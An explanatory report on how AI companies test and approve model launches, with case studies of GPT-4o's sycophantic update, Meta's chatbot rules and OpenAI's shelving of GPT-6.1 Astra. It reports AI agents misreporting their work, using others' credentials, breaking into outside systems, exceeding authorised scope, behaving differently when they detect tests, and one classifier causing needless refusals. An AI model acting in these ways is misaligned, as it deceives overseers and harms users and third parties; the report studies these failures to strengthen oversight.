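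Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model they tested often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies. A product team can therefore interview a model to learn whether it understands a rule, but the team still has to watch what the model does. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation.

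### Tests made from real conversations

Building a test from real use can make it look less like a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders count how often the replies break each rule, and the team uses the results to forecast how often the model will break those rules after release. Once the model is released, the team runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

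GPT-5.2 behaved in these simulations much as it did in real use:

| What the team measured | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | Almost 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how someone is checking or scoring it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% |

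The forecasts were useful but far from perfect. Across several GPT-5 releases, the team looked at prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which is about what guessing would achieve.

The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, which assumes that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was better for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not better overall, so the data didn't support the researchers' preregistered hypothesis that it would outperform the baseline. Many rates had hardly changed between the two models, which made the baseline more accurate. Where rates did change by at least half, the simulation did better in eight of 11 cases. Such changes are the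 main concern in a launch review, so the simulation is useful, but a company that relied on its exact numbers would be overconfident.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. A service that gives ten million replies a day would have about 3,500 cases a day instead of the predicted 170.

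The simulation's sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The study also did not set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in fewer than about three in 100,000 replies. The method needs user conversations from an earlier version of the product, which a new companion app does not have. Its makers could use public conversations instead, as Williams and colleagues did with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using OpenAI's recent data.

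Random samples can also miss problems in less common languages. They include whatever languages people write in, which is an advantage over a test written only in English. But if one conversation in 1,000 is in Swahili, a sample of 100,000 contains only about 100 of them. If the model gives a harmful answer in 1% of those, the team should expect to see about one case. A team that cares about Swahili speakers has to collect more of their conversations and report those results separately.

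### Long conversations and full products

OpenAI's ChatGPT simulation generates one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user and a model influence each other over an evening. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues also simulated several turns, but their forecasts did not meaningfully improve. That is reassuring for faults visible in one reply, such as sexual content, but less so for the companion app, where the harm may be that someone gradually stops seeing friends.

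Long tasks cause a similar problem for agents, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to a bad result. OpenAI says a useful evaluation should match the length of the tasks the model will do in real use. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use.

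The software around a model also affects test results. To find out why the GPT-5.4 forecasts had gone wrong, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and compared the new replies with the originals. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference had to come mostly from the test setup. Differences in the setup accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The team estimates that with a perfect copy of the live product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

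An added safeguard can cause new faults. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology questions than Claude 4 Sonnet, mainly because Anthropic had given Opus an extra classifier to block dangerous requests. One refused request was for a study plan in synthetic biology, which posed no weapons risk. A test of Opus without the classifier would have missed the refusals the classifier caused.

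Copying the full product is hardest for agents, because testers can't let an unreleased model act on real files and accounts. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool use and read-only access to network services. A detector was then given a real transcript and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, about the same as guessing. OpenAI has since warned that inconsistencies in simulated tools can still reveal a test, and that better models will detect more of them.

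### Releasing in stages

Because no simulation is perfect, companies also expand access to models gradually. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in a closed environment without live internet access, use by employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

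Employees' real work can reveal faults that nobody would have thought to test. One OpenAI agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages and it interpreted the instruction as covering the alerts. To find failures too rare or dangerous to wait for, OpenAI uses auditing agents, AI systems that keep changing a task until the model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. As with red teaming, such discoveries don't show how often users will encounter the failures.

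OpenAI acknowledges that monitors can miss misbehaviour and that its employees' work isn't typical of other uses. Guardrails also limit what the company can learn, because when a filter blocks an action, no one sees what the model would have done next. For some products, internal use may hardly help at all. For example, a few months of trials among OpenAI's engineers would provide very little evidence about how a companion app treats a lonely 15-year-old.

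## Case reports: a missed fault, a bad rule and releases that were stopped

A few launch decisions are public in enough detail to show where checks worked and where they failed. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests missed a serious fault in ChatGPT. That August, journalists revealed that Meta's written rules let its chatbots flirt with children, so even a perfect test against those rules would not have flagged the flirting. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models they had already trained.

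### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists replies that users reported. In one, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. In another, it said it was proud of someone who said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. The brief also describes more serious cases, including a death, but doesn't tie them to this update.

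OpenAI's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was mostly about training. The company had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Later that week, in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it went through the review as well:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results were generally good |
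| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced designers who talked to it | Some said its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No evaluation tracked sycophancy |
| Red teaming | Known harms and new risks, for frontier models and risky new products | OpenAI mentions no red teaming of this update |
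| Small A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a few users who got the new version | Those users seemed to like it |

The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, and OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But nobody had turned the rule into a test that ran before each launch, so enforcing it depended on somebody noticing that the model had broken it.

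The evaluations that could block a release were designed mainly to test how the model responded to people with bad intentions. A tester can easily write a request for bomb-making instructions and check that the model refuses. The user who had stopped taking medication wasn't asking for anything forbidden, and a warm reply might pass a check for dangerous instructions. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but it mostly used them to track overall progress.

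The A/B tests had a different weakness. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, then used the same kind of ratings to judge the finished model. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the model more agreeable in training and then made the agreeable model look better in testing. This is a common-cause failure, and a larger test wouldn't have fixed it. If 55% of people prefer the flattering answer, asking 100,000 people instead of 1,000 would only make the company more certain of that preference.

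OpenAI had also tested several changes separately before combining them, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each looked beneficial. The company initially thought that together they had weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy. It evaluated the combined model, but with the same tests that couldn't detect the problem.

The remaining check was the expert testers, some of whom were uneasy, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI trusted its good metrics over their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. In hindsight it plainly was, but OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they had doubts before every other launch, managers would have learned very little from their doubts about this one. A company that wants to use such impressions well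 should record them before each launch and later compare them with what happened.

The size of the update may have mattered too, and one of OpenAI's conclusions was that no launch is small. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and it didn't announce this one in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. A routine change to a nearly year-old model would not obviously qualify for red teaming under OpenAI's criteria.

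OpenAI found the fault quickly after release. It began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, finished on Friday, and watched user feedback and internal data over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a fault that lasted a few days could affect many of them.

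A company can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as the reason for postponing the company's open model indefinitely in July 2025 to run further safety checks, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. The GPT-4o update did limited damage partly because OpenAI ran the model on its own systems and could replace it. With an open model, a company has to find such faults before release.

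### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said these could block a launch even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even if users liked the new version. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, announce subtle updates and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early.

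At first outsiders had little way of checking OpenAI's fixes. In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that the company had published only general summaries of them and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It also asked who had authorised the April launch and what score the update had needed to pass.

Later documents show that OpenAI now tests more kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on hallucination, obeying restrictions and not deceiving users. One mental health test uses simulated users who put pressure on the model over a conversation, which is closer to how the GPT-4o problem appeared in real use. None of the headings in the chapters on safety, health and alignment mentions sycophancy, though OpenAI may test for it under another name. A section on a behaviour also does not show that a bad result would have stopped the release.

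Better evidence came in September 2026, when OpenAI refused to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception, not sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI had mostly just tracked its tests for deception.

A company that blocks releases over personality also has to decide what a good personality is. InfoCity's *GPT-5.2 ən “sıxıcı” və ən sərt senzuralı neyroşəbəkə adlandırıldı* (2025) reports that users complained that GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, was corporate, overcautious and emotionless. On a benchmark of how freely models answer, it scored 0.324, the lowest of any model listed, while GPT-4o-Mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, scored 0.765. OpenAI defended GPT-5.2 as safer and more resistant to prompt injection. Nobody has shown that the sycophancy episode caused this caution, but the complaints are a reason for a launch test to penalise coldness as well as flattery.

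### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta's rule was itself the problem, whereas in the GPT-4o case OpenAI had a sensible rule but no test for it. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products. The document ran to more than 200 pages and covered Meta AI, the company's assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including Meta's chief ethicist, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story.

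These rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child. One reply marked as acceptable praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, but chatbots could not describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules also let Meta AI argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and falsely claim that a living member of the British royal family had a disease if it said the claim was untrue.

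The document had the detail testers usually ask for. It gave separate answers for several slightly different requests for sexualised pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, and for one of them suggested a picture of her holding an enormous fish instead. For violent scenes, it allowed a man to threaten a woman with a chainsaw but not to attack her with it. Two testers using the document would probably have agreed about most pictures.

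If Meta's testers had posed as 14-year-olds in 1,000 conversations and the chatbot had flirted in 300 of them, a grader following the standards exactly would have recorded no violations for the flirting. More conversations or more graders wouldn't have changed the result. Red-teamers might have objected if Meta had asked them to look for harm in general rather than for breaches of the standards.

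It's unclear how so many people came to approve these examples. A document of that length might contain a thousand examples, and each department may have read only the parts that concerned it and trusted the others to read the rest. Or the approvers may have read the passages on children and accepted them. If nobody read the examples closely, Meta needed a better way of reviewing them, but if people read and approved them, it needed different judgment from its senior leaders.

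Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and conflicted with Meta's policies, which prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. Stone also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Other passages that Reuters had questioned remained in place, and Meta declined to share the revised version.

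If Stone was right, the company had a general policy that banned this behaviour and detailed examples that permitted it. People training a model or labelling its replies would normally follow the examples, because they show how to handle a particular sentence. A company can look for such contradictions before it tests any product. It could give raters only the general policy, ask them to judge each worked example, and have a senior reviewer check every example where the raters disagree with the document. Raters who knew only that Meta banned sexualised content involving children would surely have flagged the example about the shirtless eight-year-old.

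The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers. Only the leaked document showed that Meta's rules allowed some of this behaviour. Without it, a reader might have assumed that the chatbots were breaking the rules and that the company needed better filters. This is a good argument for publishing product-level policies, as Google does for the Gemini app.

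Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, distinguished between letting a user post troubling material and producing it oneself. Meta's rules on demeaning statements and labelled falsehoods are easier to understand as rules for users' posts. A social network might reasonably leave up a user's offensive essay, but Meta has a harder time justifying one that its own assistant writes.

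In September 2025, the US senator Markey (2025) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how staff added examples to the document, who approved them, and whether red-teamers had access to it and used it. Their use of it matters because, if they took their definition of a successful attack from the document, the people meant to discover unexpected harm were working with the same mistake as everyone else.

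The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) describes changes that Meta had announced by the end of August 2025 and called interim. The company would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers and to direct them to professional help. It also banned romantic conversations with teenagers. They lost access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" and could use only characters meant for education and creativity. Another Meta spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, acknowledged that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. This admitted more than Stone's claim that the examples were inconsistent with sound policies.

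The new rules are easier to test, because a grader can tell whether a chatbot has discussed an eating disorder. But they may be too blunt. A 16-year-old who wants to know how to support a friend with anorexia would get a referral, even though a careful answer might help more. Meta probably had reason to accept that drawback while it worked on something better.

### The model OpenAI refused to release

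OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it its most aligned model so far. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, it was more likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October for use in ChatGPT and the programming agent Codex, but on September 28 OpenAI said it would not release the model. In internal tests, the new model had shown more deceptive behaviour than GPT-6 Astra, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

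The fault was closely connected to OpenAI's effort to make its agents less "lazy", so that they would keep working when they met an obstacle. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a meeting room and the booking system rejects its login. A lazy agent gives up at once. A persistent one looks for another room or asks the user for help, but it might also use a colleague's password that it finds in a shared file. A test that scores only whether the agent booked the room would rank an agent that used the password above one that gave up.

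OpenAI therefore needed separate tests for whether the model finished the task, stayed within its permissions and reported honestly on what it had done. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on the first but fell short on the other two. In April 2025 OpenAI had let good results on some measures outweigh doubts about another, but this time it did not. The evidence was also stronger, because the later decision rested on test results as well as testers' impressions.

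Academics who commented in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but objected that it had depended on a voluntary process. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted outsiders to be able to find out how OpenAI had decided. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying cause, so a company needs evidence that the improvement holds outside those tests. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that testing AI agents individually can't always predict how they will behave as a group. A launch review that tests only a single agent may therefore miss problems that appear when many interact.

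News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. OpenAI moved on to another version. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol came out at OpenAI's developer conference at the end of September, so the refusal applied to only one of the models OpenAI was about to launch. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, about seven weeks after the refusal.

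OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the replacement scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it told users about its work, and the replacement still had a problem with honest reporting. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which appears to concern the same fault.

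The two decisions may well be consistent. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been far worse than its successor, and it also exceeded its authority. But OpenAI's summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra rather than with the rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, so readers can't tell how much better the released models are than the rejected one. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because models are getting better at recognising tests. That doesn't necessarily follow, since OpenAI's experiments found that recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, which makes any comparison between their scores less certain.

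Comparing each model only with the one before it can also miss small declines that add up. A reviewer can easily notice a sudden decline, which may be how OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra. But if an agent misreports 2% of its tasks and each new version is allowed to be a fifth worse than the last, the fifth new version could misreport about 5%. A company can avoid this by also setting a fixed limit that no version may exceed. OpenAI may have such a limit for honest reporting, but it hasn't included one in its public explanation.

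OpenAI also planned to limit the version of the released model that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a small, separately approved group. The same model can therefore pass review for only some users. Similarly, Anthropic had made Claude Mythos available only to approved organisations earlier in 2026.

### Pauses that came before the launch review

In the week before it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models. It had disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation (Associated Press, 2026). The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training had resumed by mid-November, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access.

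Most of these incidents happened during internal evaluations, not while customers were using a product. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases from 2026 at several companies. In July OpenAI said its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google each reported break-ins during tests of their models' cybersecurity skills.

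Tests meant to protect the public had themselves caused harm, so someone needed to check beforehand what the model could reach and who would notice if it got out. Cutting off internet access is a sensible response, but an agent on a closed network encounters fewer of the situations it will face in real use, so the company learns less about how the finished product will behave.

Anthropic's announcement of November 30, 2026 also concerned training more than product launches, although many headlines reported a delayed model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and use the time to protect its models against theft and make their behaviour more reliable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety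 work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic had separately postponed the general release of some models it had already trained, and had limited its own staff's use of another while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that the company was waiting until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse met a higher standard. These decisions are closer to a launch review, which a model can fail because the safeguards around it aren't ready, even if nobody has found a new fault in the model itself. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly.

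Anthropic kept releasing other models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on November 9. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, argues that the products that mattered commercially arrived on time, and that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either the original training date or the new one. The second point is right, and it applies to any schedule that only the company has seen. However, there is some support for the delay, because Anthropic had mentioned it in its October filing to sell shares to the public, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. The newsletter accepts for that reason that the company did move something.

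A delay is also more convincing when it is long enough to hurt the company. By Amodei's account, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of its lead of several months over competitors. A six-week delay before training starts is a smaller sacrifice, and Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough to end the delay.

### Refusals that stay private

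These cases became public because the GPT-4o update annoyed users, Reuters obtained Meta's rules, and customers were expecting GPT-6.1 Astra. When a reviewer tells a team to drop a feature that nobody outside the company has heard of, the decision usually goes unreported. Case reports can therefore show how a check fails or succeeds, but they are poor evidence of how often it does either.

The public record can be misleading, as two imaginary companies show. The first has 50 seriously faulty products in a year, and its reviewers stop 40 of them. The second has 12, and its reviewers stop two. Each company releases ten faulty products, and journalists find out about five from each. The companies look equally bad, although the first catches 80% of its serious faults and the second only 17%. Counting announced refusals wouldn't help much either, because each company chooses which ones to announce.

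In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude, and Amodei decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, published in 2024, attributes the decision more to worry about the consequences, including a race between AI companies, than to a particular failed test. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic probably lost billions of dollars by waiting, and the race began anyway. A company's checks control only its own product, so a competitor with less cautious reviewers may soon release something similar.

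Like the 2026 refusals, that one concerned a new general-purpose model. Documented refusals of a single feature are much rarer. Meta did withdraw part of a product when it removed certain characters for teenagers, but it did so after release and under public pressure.

OpenAI's planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT is a closer example of a check on one feature. In December 2025, InfoCity reported that OpenAI intended to introduce it early in 2026 but did not yet have a reliable way to check ages everywhere. Unofficial reports suggested that users in some countries might have to show identity documents, while AI would estimate ages elsewhere.

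A safety test of the model alone could not show whether such a feature was ready, because much depended on the age check. Suppose a million people ask for adult mode and 50,000 of them are under 18. If the age check catches 90% of the minors and wrongly turns away 5% of the adults, it lets in 5,000 minors and refuses 47,500 adults. As with the threshold of a filter, someone at the company has to decide whether those numbers are acceptable before the feature is released.

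## What people who run reviews report

Since 2019, researchers have interviewed many of the people who check AI products, usually anonymously, about how much power they have, when product teams consult them and what happens when they object. Journalists have added accounts from inside OpenAI and Meta.

### From volunteers to paid staff

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. All worked on responsible AI, which includes finding and preventing harm from AI products. Eleven did this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Employers mostly judged them on work that brought in revenue, and volunteers struggled to fit this work into their performance reviews. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated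 possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

A few years later, more people had official roles but still lacked authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology and consulting companies. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. Product teams were usually friendly, but ethics staff couldn't require changes before a launch and had to rely on persuasion. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

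Conditions have improved somewhat since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The more recent studies describe dedicated staff and established testing procedures, and some employees now have formal targets that include documentation. But in more than 120 of the studies, people said their companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Reviewers often had to work within timelines and budgets set by product teams, and some could make only superficial checks. Startups had even less time for this work. Five of the nine researchers behind the review work at Microsoft, so they know the industry well but aren't entirely independent of it.

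### Why the launch date usually wins

People interviewed by Ali and colleagues said that ethics staff were commonly consulted only after leaders had set a launch date and the team had trained its model. Any serious recommendation at that point threatened the date. The reviewer had to convince a product manager, who could ask for proof that the harm was real.

The proof could be almost impossible to supply. The intern with three bosses worked at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged, and his team was supposed to show that slowing users down would save more money than it cost. He never saw evidence that strong while he worked there.

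Suppose a reviewer of the companion app suspects that it sometimes encourages users to drop their friends. If it does so in one conversation in 1,000 and there is time to test only 200 before launch, the reviewer has an 18% chance of seeing the fault. If the reviewer has to prove harm, the app will probably launch on time. But 200 clean conversations would also be weak evidence of safety, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Whether the app launches therefore depends mainly on which side has to provide the evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o testers, who were overruled, were in a similar position.

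Product teams also have a reasonable complaint. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often got no clear answer. If both sides agreed on a pass mark at the start of a project, the team would know its target and the reviewer wouldn't have to argue for one in the last week. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, who had a background in philosophy, thought early consultation would remove most of the anger about delays.

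Objecting can also be risky for the reviewer. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to be the person telling teams to cancel launches, without the seniority or protection to do it. Others said that colleagues from marginalised groups felt this pressure more strongly.

### Red teams that should not win

Some red-teamers, whose job is to find embarrassing faults, have managers who would prefer that they didn't. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. The interviewees included staff at technology companies and specialist testing firms, university researchers and people on government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience in red teaming.

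Eleven interviewees said testing began after the software was built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The same tester described a government project in which six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another tester's team broke into a weather prediction system and found a flaw that the defenders could not fix. Managers were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks.

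Some teams tested only what a regulator might punish. Testers of one government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot repeat them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-worst in the industry on AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst and the safest would sacrifice customer experience. This is one engineer's account of one company, but any weakly enforced rule could create the same incentive.

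The work can be distressing, and most employers offered no formal psychological support. At one company, men who disliked checking AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. A company that treats testers this way will probably struggle to keep experienced ones.

### Who can stop a launch

Ethics staff and engineers tend to believe that product managers decide whether to delay a launch. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) sought product managers' own views. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product management jobs in several countries.

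The managers interviewed saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders had set, and didn't think they had independent authority over ethical questions. One assumed that colleagues elsewhere in the company had already approved the AI tool he was using. Another said promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". If reviewers think the product manager will stop a bad launch and the product manager thinks another department has checked it, a product can be released without anyone having decided it is safe.

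In the survey, 77% of respondents said it was unclear what responsible use of generative AI looked like, and 37% mentioned a lack of incentives. Only 14% had done red teaming or similar testing. The survey included people who only used chatbots at work, and almost a quarter of respondents were in product marketing, so the 14% figure doesn't measure the share of AI products that companies red-team.

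Smith and colleagues found that the odds of red teaming were about 14 times higher among people whose employers had a policy on generative AI. Comparing odds can exaggerate a difference in rates. If 3% of people whose employers had no policy did red teaming, for example, 14 times the odds would mean about 31% of people whose employers had one did, which is roughly ten times the rate. The policy may not have caused all of the difference, because companies that build their own AI products are more likely to have both a policy and a red team, and the researchers adjusted only for company size and industry.

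One proposed remedy is a veto, which would let reviewers stop a system without having to prove harm by a deadline. After their interviews, Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at which 13 groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to outside board members, to be able to stop a system without being overruled.

However, a veto that nobody can overrule has drawbacks. Reviewers make mistakes, and if dozens of people could each stop a launch, a harmless product might never come out. Reviewers whose promotions depend on launches might also be afraid to use their veto. A more practical rule would let reviewers refuse a launch, but allow a named executive to overrule them in writing and take responsibility for the decision.

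### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. A current tester called the change reckless. Asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated framework for severe risks.

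Eight sources make it likely that testers were short of time. The comparison with GPT-4 is less informative, because a company with better automated tests might do overnight what once took weeks. Automation saves much less time when a test turns up something strange. A tester who notices on Monday that a model seems too eager to agree with people can't design a new evaluation, run it and interpret the results by Thursday.

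OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update two weeks after the report. Nobody has shown that short testing was the cause, and more time would have helped only if the company had used it to investigate its testers' doubts. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is good evidence that its launch dates can move, but it doesn't show how long testers normally get.

### Meta's automated reviews

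Meta used to require human risk assessors to approve a product update before it could reach users, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Internal documents that the American broadcaster NPR obtained showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" listing the risks and what it must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but people still review some projects, such as those with new risks or those whose teams ask for help.

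Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that experts still handled new and complicated issues. However, the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, later objected to the coverage and said, "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." According to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, Sherman said that people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and anything it flags goes to a person. He also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions, and said the process would start in areas including AI governance and youth protection.

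These accounts can be reconciled, since people at Meta may set the rules while nobody reviews a particular product before it launches. The safety of that arrangement depends on whether the questions catch unusual products and whether teams answer them well. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, doubted that teams would answer them well. He told Allyn and Bond that most engineers and product managers aren't privacy experts, that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

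In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* (Radical Compliance) reports more than 100 cuts, while *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) gives no number. Michel Protti, who runs compliance and privacy for Meta's products, told staff that automation had reduced the need for some roles.

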